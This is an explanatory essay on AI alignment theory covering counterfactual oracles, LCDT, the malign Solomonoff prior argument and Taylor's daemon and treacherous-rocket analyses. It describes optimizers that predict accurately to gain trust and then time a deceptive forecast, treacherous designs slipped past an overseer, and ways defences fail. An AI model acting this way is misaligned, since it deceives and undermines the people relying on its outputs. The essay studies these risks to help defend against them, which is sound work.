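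### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and this one chooses its answers as if nobody would read them. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and only the erased answers are scored. Since an erased forecast can't influence readers, the system can't improve its score by influencing them.

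Suppose that without any forecast, the port has a 0.2 chance of a shortage. The predictor then does best by forecasting 0.2. In most weeks, though, the captains read the forecast, and the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. The predictor no longer has an incentive to manipulate the captains, but its forecast still affects them and is too low in the weeks when they read it.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks usually want to prevent them, so they want predictions that will turn out false once people act on them. A forecast of what would happen without a warning serves that purpose, but it is less useful to a planner that has to decide where to refuel after everyone has seen the warning.

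Each erasure also leaves the planner without a forecast. If the company erases one forecast in fifty, it gets only about ten scored forecasts in ten years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. Readers can then see every answer, but the design relies on that model to predict correctly what would happen if nobody read them.

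The predictor could still affect the port's supply in a week when the company erases its forecast. If a slow run leaves the planner less time, the ship may take a different route and buy its fuel elsewhere, which could affect whether the port runs short, so the score could still reward slowness. Forecasts from earlier weeks are also a problem. If the captains read one this week and fill their tanks, they may make next week's supply easier to predict, and next week's forecast may be one that counts toward the score. A training process that kept predictors with good scores over many months could select for this kind of influence, much as population-based training did in the experiments.

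Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information the answer can carry. This restricts the oracle's ability to influence events through its answer, but doesn't remove its incentive to do so.

### Reasoning as if others won't respond

A decision rule called LCDT, short for "Lonely CDT", removes the incentive by changing how the agent chooses actions rather than how it is scored. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* introduced it as a modification of causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent takes the action with the best effects according to its model of what causes what. An LCDT agent alters that model before choosing. Wherever a causal path leads from its action to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions, it cuts the last link in the path. It then predicts those decisions using a fixed prior over its own action,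 which is a set of probabilities that doesn't depend on what it actually does.

If the fuel predictor followed LCDT, it would treat the captains' behaviour as unaffected by its forecast. Suppose it expects, from its prior, that its forecasts average m. It would then forecast a shortage with probability 0.1 + 0.8m. If m is 0.5, the forecast is 0.5, which is correct. If m is 0.2, the forecast is 0.26, but the true probability is about 0.31. The predictor doesn't try to influence the captains, but its forecast is accurate only if its prior is.

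The most obvious objection to LCDT is that an agent that believes it can't affect others can't cooperate with them either. The post concedes that such an agent couldn't ask a person to open a door. If its reward depended on a human's approval, it would be indifferent among all its actions. The post argues that LCDT agents could still be useful for imitating other systems, which doesn't require influencing anyone. A commenter suggested that the rule might work well when the reward comes from a sensor, since the agent would then have less reason to manipulate bystanders.

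LCDT also must identify which parts of its model are agents. If it modelled a captain as nerves and muscles and labelled none of them an agent, it would cut no link and could plan to manipulate him. The company might have the same problem with a simple script that orders fuel whenever the forecast is high. The post suggests that a capable model may learn the concept of an agent anyway, or that LCDT could copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, which would err on the side of caution. The commenter thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

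The same commenter tried to show that LCDT could still lead to deception. In his example, a footballer shoots from so close that the goalkeeper must dive before seeing the kick. The footballer kicks better to the left, but the goalkeeper expects this, so the footballer kicks right. Another participant replied that the kick has no effect on the dive, so LCDT has no causal link to cut and the footballer chooses just as under causal decision theory. The commenter agreed and said a proper test would need repeated games in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks.

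Participants also questioned whether an agent can coherently plan with a model it knows is false. The post answers a related worry, about competence, by saying that the cuts apply only when the agent makes a decision, so it can keep and update an accurate model the rest of the time.

The prior is harder to defend. The post says it is unclear how to compute one. The choice of prior makes no difference in the post's test problems, but it determines the forecast in the fuel example. A predictor with a prior that it always forecasts 1 would report 0.9, producing a shortage with probability 0.82 and an expected loss of 0.154, which is lower than the accurate predictor's 0.25. If the company kept copying whichever LCDT predictor scored best, it could therefore end up with self-fulfilling forecasts, even though each predictor chose its forecast as if it had no influence on the captains.

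## Simulated agents inside an idealized predictor

Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, treats every program that reproduces its data as a possible explanation. Some of those programs may simulate whole universes with agents living in them. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such agents could take over the method's predictions and influence anyone who relied on them. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so this is a thought experiment, but it describes an optimizer that nobody built, trained or selected for its goal.

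### How Solomonoff induction predicts

Suppose the ship's sensors produce a string of 0s and 1s, and the planner wants to predict the next bit. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the string so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a string x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

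M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Researchers call M the Solomonoff prior, or the universal prior. Write x0 and x1 for the string followed by a 0 or a 1. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

For example, suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far. One is 100 bits long and outputs 1 next, and the other is 110 bits long and outputs 0. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 1 is about 99.9%. If the next bit is 0, it rules out the shorter program, and the longer one determines later predictions. A group of programs can also act as a single probabilistic hypothesis. If programs with 99% of the group's weight output 1 next, the group assigns a probability of 0.99 to a 1.

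Program length depends on the programming language, so each language has its own version of the prior. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a program that takes a trillion years has the same weight as one of the same length that takes a second. This is one reason the method is impractical. Another is that nobody can compute M exactly, even in principle, because no procedure can always tell whether a program that has produced nothing for a long time will ever produce its next bit.

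### How agents could get into the predictions

Xu (2020) sets out Christiano's argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, starting with the point that the shortest program for a task may be a roundabout one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call a built-in function that runs it. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacks, these programs would bypass them.

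A program that reproduces the ship's sensor data could simulate the sensor and the sea around it. It could also simulate the whole universe from the beginning and read off what the sensor records. That would take vastly more computation, but the program might be shorter, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the sea is in now. The program would still have to specify where in the universe to find the sensor. Alternatively, it could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have their own reasons to work out what the sensor will record.

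Xu argues that a short program may be enough to produce a universe with inhabitants. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that an 8-byte starting pattern, eight cells by eight, could eventually give rise to intelligent life, and that 2 more bytes could specify which cell to read as output and how often. With the shortest version of the rules, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He allows for a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes and says he is no expert on how complicated the starting pattern would have to be.

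Agents in such a universe might work out its physics and discover that a short program could describe it. They would then know that their behaviour affects the Solomonoff prior, because some programs simulate their universe and output part of what happens there. They couldn't see which part, but they could work out the simplest output rules and try to control the parts of their universe that those rules depend on. Xu's example is a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control that program's output by moving iron. This program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but agents could look for simpler rules and use many of them at once.

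The agents would next look for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. They would predict the data there and write their predictions wherever a simple rule might read them. As long as these predictions were right, the program simulating the agents would survive alongside the honest programs. When a decision they cared about came up, they could write a false prediction.

Xu argues that this plan doesn't make the program longer, because the program needs no instruction about when to start lying. It specifies only a universe and an output rule, and the agents who evolve there choose when to start, for example after a million bits of correct predictions.

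### Whether their program could be shorter than the honest one

How much the agents affect the prediction depends on the weight of their program relative to the honest programs. Xu estimates that by the time anyone used the prior for an important decision, its data would contain at least a million bytes of information, so specifying a universe of agents might take a thousandth of that or less. This shows that the agents' program is short compared with the data, but not that it is shorter than an honest explanation of the data.

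Their possible advantage comes from what Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update. An honest program has to pick out one sensor from all the places in a universe that could produce data. The agents can ignore most of those places, because they gain influence only where someone makes an important decision using a version of the prior in which the agents' own universe is simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on these cases, the agents could give each one between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, which is equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits of program length.

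Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is. Suppose the honest program needs 200 bits for the laws and starting state of our universe and 300 bits to locate the sensor, or 500 in total. The agents' program needs 130 bits for their universe and 100 for the output rule. If the agents divide their effort equally among 2^250 strings of data, each string gets a 2^(−250) share of the program's weight, which is equivalent to adding 250 bits to the program's length. The total is then 480 bits, so each string's share is 2^20, or about a million, times the honest program's weight. If they had to divide their effort among 2^290 strings, the total would be 520 bits, and each share would be about a millionth of the honest program's weight. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

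### One decisive deviation

Suppose the agents' hypothesis leads the true one by 3 to 1 when the planner asks for the probability of a gale on the usual route. The true hypothesis gives a gale the probability 0.99, but the agents want the ship to sail into it and give 0.01. The predictor averages the two according to their weights:

0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.255.

That is below the planner's 30% threshold, so it sends the ship into the gale. Once the gale has happened, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave:

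3 × 0.01 : 1 × 0.99 = 0.03 : 0.99 = 1 : 33.

The agents' share of the weight falls from 75% to about 3%. If the true hypothesis gives the right probabilities from then on, their chance of ever regaining a 3 to 1 lead is at most 1 in 99. But the ship has already set sail, and if the agents wanted only to have it lost, they have no further use for their weight.

The hostile agents needed a substantial lead in weight beforehand. At even odds, the predictor would have reported 50%, and the planner would have avoided the gale. To bring the figure down to 30%, they needed about 70% of the weight, or odds of roughly 2.4 to 1. Merely being among the hypotheses would not have been enough to change this decision, although a smaller share of the weight could change a closer one.

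### The limit on lasting influence

Solomonoff induction comes with a guarantee that seems to rule out such agents in the long run. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight w and gives the observed data probability T(x). Since M adds up the contributions of all the hypotheses, M(x) is at least w × T(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ T(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the predictor's total loss in bits, and the first term on the right is the total loss of the true hypothesis. The predictor's loss can therefore never exceed that of the true hypothesis by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however long it runs. For a 500-bit true hypothesis, the limit is 500 bits. Every deviation that the data exposes uses up part of this allowance, so enough data should leave the agents with almost no influence.

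In the gale example, the true hypothesis began with a quarter of the weight, so the remaining allowance was log₂(4), or 2 bits. The false forecast used 1.96 of them. The planner lost the ship even though the guarantee held, because the guarantee limits total error in bits but not harm. A bit lost on the gale counts the same as one lost on an unimportant prediction. Participants in the discussion of Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, disagreed about this. One defended a computable version of the method, restricted to programs below a set length and running time, because a similar bound holds for it. Another replied that an optimizer among the hypotheses could predict well on average and carefully time its few errors.

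A long practice period would help if the planner didn't use the predictor until the allowance had nearly run out. But nobody can work out from the guarantee how long to wait, because that depends on the length of the shortest true program, which nobody can compute. The agents also lose weight only when the data exposes their errors. If a false forecast keeps the ship away from a harmless strait and no instrument records the weather there, the agents lose no weight and can do the same thing again.

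However, the guarantee may not apply when the predictor is part of the world it predicts, because it assumes that some program describes the world producing the data. If people act on the predictions, as the captains did with the fuel forecasts, the data depends on M, which no program can compute. There may then be no true hypothesis with nonzero weight to use in the inequality. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies related failures in AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses its actions using this kind of prediction.

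It seems premature to conclude, as some critics do, that the malign prior is just a symptom of this problem and that a theory of prediction for agents inside their own world would remove both. Even where the data doesn't depend on the predictions, the guarantee allows a harmful error, and it can't penalize one that the data never reveals.

### Agents that cannot compute the prior

The agents also live in a universe that a program can simulate, so they can't compute M or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. nostalgebraist raised this difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), which abramdemski lists in *Malign Prior Arguments*.

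The agents could study a computable approximation instead. But a civilization that wanted useful predictions would probably choose one that favoured fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. The agents would then have hardly any influence over the approximation people use, although they would have influence over the exact prior, which nobody uses.

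Simulation is also circular. To find out what the planner's predictor will do, the agents would have to simulate a planet whose predictor runs many programs, including the one that simulates the agents. Each layer has other things to compute, so the simulation inside it runs more slowly than the layer itself. By the time the innermost copy reached the moment when the agents' output mattered, that moment would be long past in the agents' own universe.

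Defenders reply that the agents could reason about the predictor without running it. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will make officials trust him without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Similarly, a chess program can play well using a much cruder model of its opponent's later replies than of its own next move.

This makes the agents' task conceivable, but it doesn't show that they could do it. An expert can see the government he is advising, whereas the agents would have to work out from first principles which civilizations exist, how they predict and what they will decide. In reply, nostalgebraist argued that small errors in such reasoning may grow when each layer contains another approximation. The argument's defenders also accept that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power would be safe from this manipulation,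 because no agent inside it could predict more efficiently than it already did. The argument therefore works only if using a predictor well and understanding it well enough to manipulate it take different amounts of effort.

### Competition among the agents

If many universes contain agents who want to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, because some would want the ship to take the usual route and others would want it to stay away. Agents who foresaw this would expect to gain little and might not try.

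Xu answers that the weights are unlikely to be equal. Suppose a hundred groups compete, and one has a program 10 bits shorter than each of the rest. That group has 1,024 times the weight of any other and about 91% of the total, so the other 99 can't cancel its influence even if they all agree. Different groups may also care about different decisions. If a hundred groups did have equal weight, each could try to exert influence with 1% probability. Each would then get a hundredth of the benefit on average without wasting effort on a contest. This would require groups that can never communicate to settle on the same policy by reasoning about one another.

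The agents might also decide against simulating other civilizations because it takes computing power they could use for things they value at home. Xu thinks a large civilization might still consider it worthwhile, since one investigation could give it influence in many universes. But if the outcome depended on tiny historical details, each case would need its own precise simulation.

### Wyeth's change of mind

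Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory behind AIXI, originally rejected the argument. He thought that if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and that believing it would not count as being attacked. He changed his mind in 2025 because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data will come from something that makes predictions. Under the prior, the data could just as well describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest hypothesis needs bits to specify a sensor attached to a computer or a brain.

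Wyeth calls the universe that uses the predictor Predictoria and the one that tries to influence it Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they simulate places with decision-makers and ignore the stars and dust. Their hypothesis can therefore leave out most of the description needed to pick out those places, but it has to include a description of Adversaria's own physics. Wyeth could not tell which of these two descriptions is longer.

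He quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai, in which both universes have the same physics. The program for the real Predictoria then consists of the physics, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a simulated Predictoria has the same physics, but with Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion of these simulations. If the two programs are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. The number of simulations may not help much, though, because picking out one of a trillion arbitrary places takes about 40 bits. That reduces each simulation's weight by a factor of a trillion, which cancels the gain from having so many.

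The hypothesis also has to specify when Adversaria intervenes. Wyeth assumes that pivotal moments have short descriptions, so they must be rare. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is less than one in a million of the first 2^40 moments. As history goes on and nothing strange happens, Predictoria should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But it may learn slowly, and the possibility that it is in one could influence its decisions for many years, especially around important events.

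Wyeth still has many reservations. Adversaria must have simple physics but produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time could take too many bits. It needs a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care strongly about universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't compute. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all these conditions hold, he doesn't think Adversaria's hypothesis starts with much more weight than the alternatives, and it loses weight over time. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, but he no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious logical error.

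Another participant in that discussion suggested that a better decision rule would solve the problem, because simulators would have no reason to simulate a planner that would never give in to them. This resembles the updateless commitments that Soto discussed. The objection is that the planner needs beliefs about its situation before any decision rule can recommend an action, and those beliefs come from the prior. A manipulated prediction looks to the planner like any other belief, so a commitment to ignore manipulation doesn't help unless the planner can identify which predictions to ignore.

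### Attempts to make induction benign

Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* goes through several possible fixes. In its example, people use a predictor to learn in advance what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, which is close to deliberately simulating an adviser.

One fix is to give the predictor the anthropic update that the agents already use. It would then treat itself as part of the world and assign a probability to being each of the predictors that receive the same data. But aliens could build many predictors, feed them that data and follow it with a message of their choice. If they built 999 for every natural one, and the predictor assigned equal probability to being any of them, it would give the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%.

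Taylor argued that even if the predictor disregarded simulations, the aliens could use real planets as "zoos", with life much like ours and tiny machines that control what the person in the room says. A natural Earth might differ from a zoo in how much its decisions affect the rest of the universe, so the predictor could give more weight to places with more influence. It would then need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control over something that only seemed important. Taylor was pessimistic about solving this before having a reliable way to predict anything.

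Penalizing long computations looks more promising. Xu describes the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Running for 2^100 steps adds 100 bits, so a program that simulates a universe until life evolves would receive a large penalty. Taylor doubts that this is enough, because a fast program could reason about what aliens would probably do without simulating them. Xu also cites alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a fast program might search for and run another program that was not chosen for speed. Whether small circuits avoid daemons is a separate version of this question.

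Xu also considers choosing the version of the prior at random, for instance by making the programming language depend on precise historical details. Agents who couldn't predict the language couldn't concentrate on cases where it favoured them, so they would lose most of the anthropic update. This approach fails if the agents can simulate the history accurately, or if groups favoured by different languages cooperate.

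Xu suggests that the problem may not matter in practice because the Solomonoff prior is so hard to compute. A reviewer whose review was published with his post disagrees, and thinks any powerful predictor could be vulnerable if it favors simple explanations, describes the world only through its own observations and can reason about which civilizations are likely to exist. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. If they are right, making the predictor computable wouldn't by itself remove the danger. But the argument that a practical predictor is vulnerable would then depend on what that predictor can represent, and the short length of the Game of Life would no longer be evidence for it.

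### The four questions, and a discarded prediction

The optimizer comes from the hypothesis space. Solomonoff induction includes every program, including any short one that simulates a universe containing agents. A program gains weight by predicting accurately, but that requirement doesn't give the agents their goals. Those would come from the agents' own history, and influencing the planner would serve them only if the agents cared about what happened outside their universe.

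The simulated agents would also have to infer, without any message from the planner, that someone like the planner exists, which version of the prior it uses, what data it has seen and which forecast would change its decision. Inside an ideal predictor they could use any amount of computation to do this, because a program's running time does not reduce its weight. They would influence the planner through the stated output, so even a perfect proof of noninterference in the relaxed sense would not rule this out.

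If the planner discards the prediction, the agents lose this way of influencing the planner. In the idealized case they have no other, because M is a mathematical function that uses no memory, produces no heat and takes no time from the planner. The agents also lose their reason to imitate this particular stream of data, since they were looking for predictions that someone would use.

An approximation running on the ship's computer would still use time and memory, so it could affect the route by accident, and it might also do so deliberately. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post noted that the bounds on prediction error don't cover real programs that try to trick the hardware they run on. But Christiano's argument gives little reason to expect this from simulated agents. Accurate predictions give them weight in the forecast but no control over the processor. To exploit the processor,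 they would need to know about the particular machine as well as the decision. A program with a strict time limit would also probably stop long before any simulated life appeared.

Discarding the prediction works only if nobody uses it later. If the computer logs the prediction and an engineer consults the log to choose next month's route, the prediction still influences a choice. Agents capable of predicting the planner's decisions might also have predicted that the engineer would consult the log.

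## The simulated adviser that designs a rocket

An agent might deliberately simulate another agent to get advice, whereas the agents in a malign predictor arrive as part of a hypothesis that nobody chose. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, published on 11 February 2017, Jessica Taylor asked when a simulated adviser could manipulate the agent that consults it. Taylor, who worked at the AI alignment research institute MIRI at the time, credited Christiano with most of the ideas.

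In Taylor's example, agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization, agent B, and ask B for a design. B may have good reason to supply one that works, since a working rocket is useful for many ends. But B could also include robots programmed to pursue B's values after launch. Taylor calls such a design treacherous. The design is B's stated output, and A means to use it only to reach Neptune. B's influence therefore comes through the content of the stated output, as it did with the false gale forecast.

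Taylor found A's position odd, because it isn't obvious why A should get a better rocket by thinking about B thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. But people with powerful enough computers could end up in a similar position, because their easiest way to solve a hard mathematical problem might be to create an AI whose goals differ from theirs.

### When A can ignore B

Let z be a rocket design, written as a string of bits. S(z) is 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 if it doesn't, and T(z) is 1 if the design is treacherous and 0 if it isn't. A cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery. The exact weights don't affect the argument, so we can use

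U_A(z) = 2S(z) − T(z) and U_B(z) = S(z) + T(z).

| Rocket | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| Works, not treacherous | 2 | 1 |
| Works, treacherous | 1 | 2 |
| Fails, not treacherous | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, treacherous | −1 | 1 |

A observes facts x, and B observes facts y. These are logical facts, which follow from mathematics alone, like the billionth digit of π. The only reason an agent wouldn't know such a fact is that it hasn't done the calculation. B computes a message m from y and sends it to A, which then chooses a design.

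Taylor's main result is that if A can observe y as well, A should ignore the message. B computes m from y, so once A has taken y into account, m tells it nothing more about any design. The utility that A expects from each design is therefore the same whatever m is, and so is the best design. If A breaks ties without looking at m, its choice satisfies

d(x, y, m) = d(x, y, m′) for all m and m′,

which is the noninterference condition again. Nothing B writes can change the rocket.

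This requires A to know the conclusions of B's reasoning as well as its starting points. A student who knows the axioms of geometry can still learn something from a theorem that follows from them. If y contained only axioms, A might need the message. The result covers only the message, not covert routes such as B's running time.

### A hundred zeros

Taylor then gave a case in which A does worse because it can't observe y. The case uses a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a scrambled string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. A rocket works if the hash of its design begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of the design itself is 1. A's observation x contains no information. B's observation y contains two working designs, one that begins with 0 and one that begins with 1.

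A random design has a 2^(−100) chance of working. If A can do no better than try one string after another, it will need about 2^100 tries, or 1.3 × 10^30, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion tries per second. But if someone gives A a working design, A can confirm that it works by computing one hash.

If both agents use causal decision theory, B sends the treacherous design. A computes the hash, finds the 100 zeros and builds the rocket. A can see that the design begins with 1, so B hasn't deceived it. A accepts the design because a working treacherous rocket is worth 1 to it, while any design it found itself would almost certainly be worth 0. Changing the first bit to 0 would change the hash, and the rocket would no longer work. If A had seen y, it would have picked the other design and got 2.

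B's only real decision is which of two working designs to send. This one bit of information determines whether the rocket serves B's ends.

A could do better by committing in advance to reject any design that begins with 1. B would then get 0 for the treacherous design, since A would end up with no working rocket, and would send the other design, which gets it 1. This is another use for the updateless commitments that Soto discussed. It works only if B expects A to keep the commitment and wants a working rocket for its own sake. If B cared only about treachery, it would get 0 either way and would have no reason to help. A also has to be able to recognize treachery. In the example, A only has to check whether the design begins with 1, but in a real rocket design it might have to find a few harmful lines among millions in the robots' code.

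Taylor's model fixes y in advance, and the result about ignoring B depends on this. If B did its own searching, it could try only strings that begin with 1. A could then read everything B knew and still find only a treacherous working design, which it would accept for the same reason as before. Full access to B's knowledge makes the message irrelevant, but B may still have influenced A by choosing what to find out. To undo that, A would need to search the strings that begin with 0, which would take about 2^100 tries.

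### Whether A could absorb what B knows

If A simulates B, A's computer performs all of B's calculations. Any working design that B finds is therefore in A's memory, and Taylor thought it strange that an ideal agent wouldn't know about it. In principle, A should be able to learn every logical fact that B knows. Taylor compared this to informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough of a system's knowledge to judge the system's output.

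Taylor suggested that someone might design a reasoning algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no subagent knows anything that the whole agent doesn't. The main way this could be impossible is if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn some facts about things other than those agents, and the main agent couldn't adopt their conclusions directly. That would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. An agent with the wrong goal could then reach the highest capability only by letting agents with other goals influence its decisions.

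Logical inductors already have a version of this problem. A logical inductor runs a market in which many small programs, called traders, buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, and it uses the market prices as its probabilities for those statements. A trader may work out that a statement is true while the price is still 50%. The inductor's probability reflects this only once the trader buys, so the trades work like B's messages. Taylor noted that logical inductors are not ideal agents, so this example doesn't settle what an ideal agent could do.

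A commenter on Taylor's post questioned what "ideal" should mean, since an ideal agent might still have limited time. Suppose solving a problem exactly takes about 2^n steps, and a program that the agent only partly understands approximates the solution in about n² steps, with a small bias of unknown direction. If n is 60, the exact method takes 36 years at a billion steps per second, while the program takes a few millionths of a second. The agent would use the program, and the commenter thought the agent could reasonably treat it as an adversary acting on facts the agent doesn't have.

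Another participant replied that the agent must have some reason to believe that the program approximates the exact solution, and that anyone with such a reason could probably also learn the facts the program relies on. The commenter answered that learning them might take unreasonably long, as solving the problem exactly would. They guessed that extracting the knowledge is probably possible but conflicts with running efficiently, perhaps for a reason like the one behind P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

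The hash example gives this guess some support. Once a working design exists, recognizing it takes little computation, so A could find it in B's memory by hashing the strings stored there. But most knowledge has no such test. If B's skill consists of a million small judgements about which designs look promising, A may have no quick way to tell which judgements are sound and which favour B.

The later forum post *Open question* takes up Taylor's idea and asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task can contain a daemon. The daemon must be doing some useful work, and the part that does this work is itself a smaller circuit. A daemon also has to reason about whether to perform the task well. As long as it decides to, someone could replace that reasoning with a fixed "yes", which would make the circuit smaller and leave nothing in it that could later decide otherwise. So the smallest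 circuit should not contain a daemon. The post offers this as an intuition, not a proof, and its author thought the smallest circuits might be able to contain daemons after all. Even a proof would help A only if A could find the smallest circuit, or one close to it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for hard tasks.

### Why efficient agents may keep daemons

In a second post, on 23 February 2017, Taylor partly withdrew the first post's conclusion. Absorbing what subagents know probably makes daemons harmless in some cases, but not in all. Suppose a subagent solves a problem in ten seconds, and extracting everything it learned takes another ten. An agent that always did the extraction would take twice as long as a rival that just used the answers. Taylor concluded that maximally efficient agents will contain daemons and spend some resources on an "immune system" against them.

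The post describes an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with narrower goals below it, and further subagents below each of those. The goal can be corrupted each time it is passed down a level. Natural selection shows how much a goal can change in one step. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* calls humans daemons of natural selection, because it favoured reproductive fitness and produced people who can pursue goals that no longer promote it.

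Taylor thought that one defence would not put an efficient agent at a disadvantage to its rivals. Daemons that take over an agent will also be large optimizing systems with subagents, so without defences of their own they will lose control to daemons inside them. Unless this goes on forever, some agent's defences must eventually work. Taylor called the argument informal.

The post illustrates this with cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the cancer then can't find food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any animal that can do what whales do has to use some of its resources to suppress cancer. So cancer is no worse for whales than for other creatures that pursue different ends by the same means.

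The analogy supports a claim about how whales compare with their competitors, but a particular whale can still die of cancer. Similarly, a daemon in the ship's planner could do all the damage it wanted before it needed an immune system. It would only have to control the planner during the minute when the planner picks the route, much as the simulated agents needed only one false gale forecast.

One commenter doubted that the regress has to end. It might be "daemons all the way down", with every agent losing some value to its own daemons and gaining as much on average by taking over others. Daemons with strong immune systems would keep what they gained, but if competition inside the agent were intense enough, they would lose because of the resources their defences used. Agents would then pursue a compromise among the values of the efficient daemons, and human values would count for little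 in it. The commenter considered this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail. Humans might still get something if they coordinated and agreed to build an efficient but vulnerable agent only after confirming that the daemons' values would lead them to give humans enough in return. The commenter found this idea deeply confusing and didn't expect people to work it out.

Another commenter thought that a well-built mind wouldn't develop sophisticated daemons. The brain's visual system, for example, was optimized over a long time and never seems to attempt a takeover. This is a fair reason to doubt that every powerful process contains daemons. But the cells of a body have little to gain from turning against each other because they share almost all of their genes, and subagents found by a search may have no such common interest.

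### What ten levels of defence cost

An agent could give up some efficiency in exchange for stronger defences. Taylor worried that this loss might grow with the number of levels. She compared the agent to human society. Suppose the world spends 10% more on security to stop nations from taking it over, each nation spends 10% more to stop its cities, each city spends 10% more to stop individuals, and so on down to the parts of a cell. Total spending would then rise by much more than 10%.

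The amount of extra computation depends on what each level has to protect. If each level's defences add 10% to the computation of everything beneath it, including the lower levels' defences, each level multiplies the total by 1.1. Ten levels multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. The ship's planner could then check only about 2,300 routes in its minute instead of 6,000. If each level instead adds 10% of the original computation, ten levels double the total.

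| Levels | Each adds 10% of the original cost | Each adds 10% of everything beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 117 |

If every agent in the tree has ten subagents, ten levels are enough for ten billion subagents at the bottom. The number of levels therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of subagents. If the overhead from each level adds, the total overhead also grows logarithmically. If it multiplies, the total grows faster, roughly as the number of subagents raised to the power 0.04.

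No fixed factor covers agents of every size in either case, so no one could prove that a well-defended agent is always within a constant factor of the most efficient one. Taylor was unsure how realistic the picture of nested levels is, but thought it plausible enough to hinder any formal analysis. The commenter who raised "daemons all the way down" agreed about the proof, but thought a logarithmic overhead was quite unlikely to make the problem unrecoverable in practice.

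Engineers could avoid the overhead if they knew that no daemon could arise. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article probably from 2016, describes conditions that would ensure this wherever a system applies optimization pressure. The pressure might be reliably too weak to create a daemon, or the search might cover a space too restricted to contain one, such as small networks with three layers and no loops. The planner's list of candidate routes is also this restricted, because a route is only a sequence of places and can't search for anything. But a restricted search can't find the general methods that made B worth consulting, so for harder problems, restricting the search also gives up efficiency.

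### An agent that cares only about mathematics

Some designs give an agent a goal about an idealized computation and none about the physical world, such as maximizing a score in a mathematical model of its own program. Taylor called such goals platonic and argued that they make the daemon problem worse, even though they seem safe because the agent has no reason to interfere with anything outside the model.

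An agent like this would still defend itself, but only against attacks that can happen in the model. Suppose it estimates quantities by random sampling and stops before the estimates are exact. A corrupted subagent could exploit the remaining errors. These errors are part of the idealized computation and would lower the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to guard against them. But the program runs on a physical computer, where repeated access to one row of memory can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The model doesn't include these flips, so the agent has no reason to prevent them, even if its subagents can cause them.

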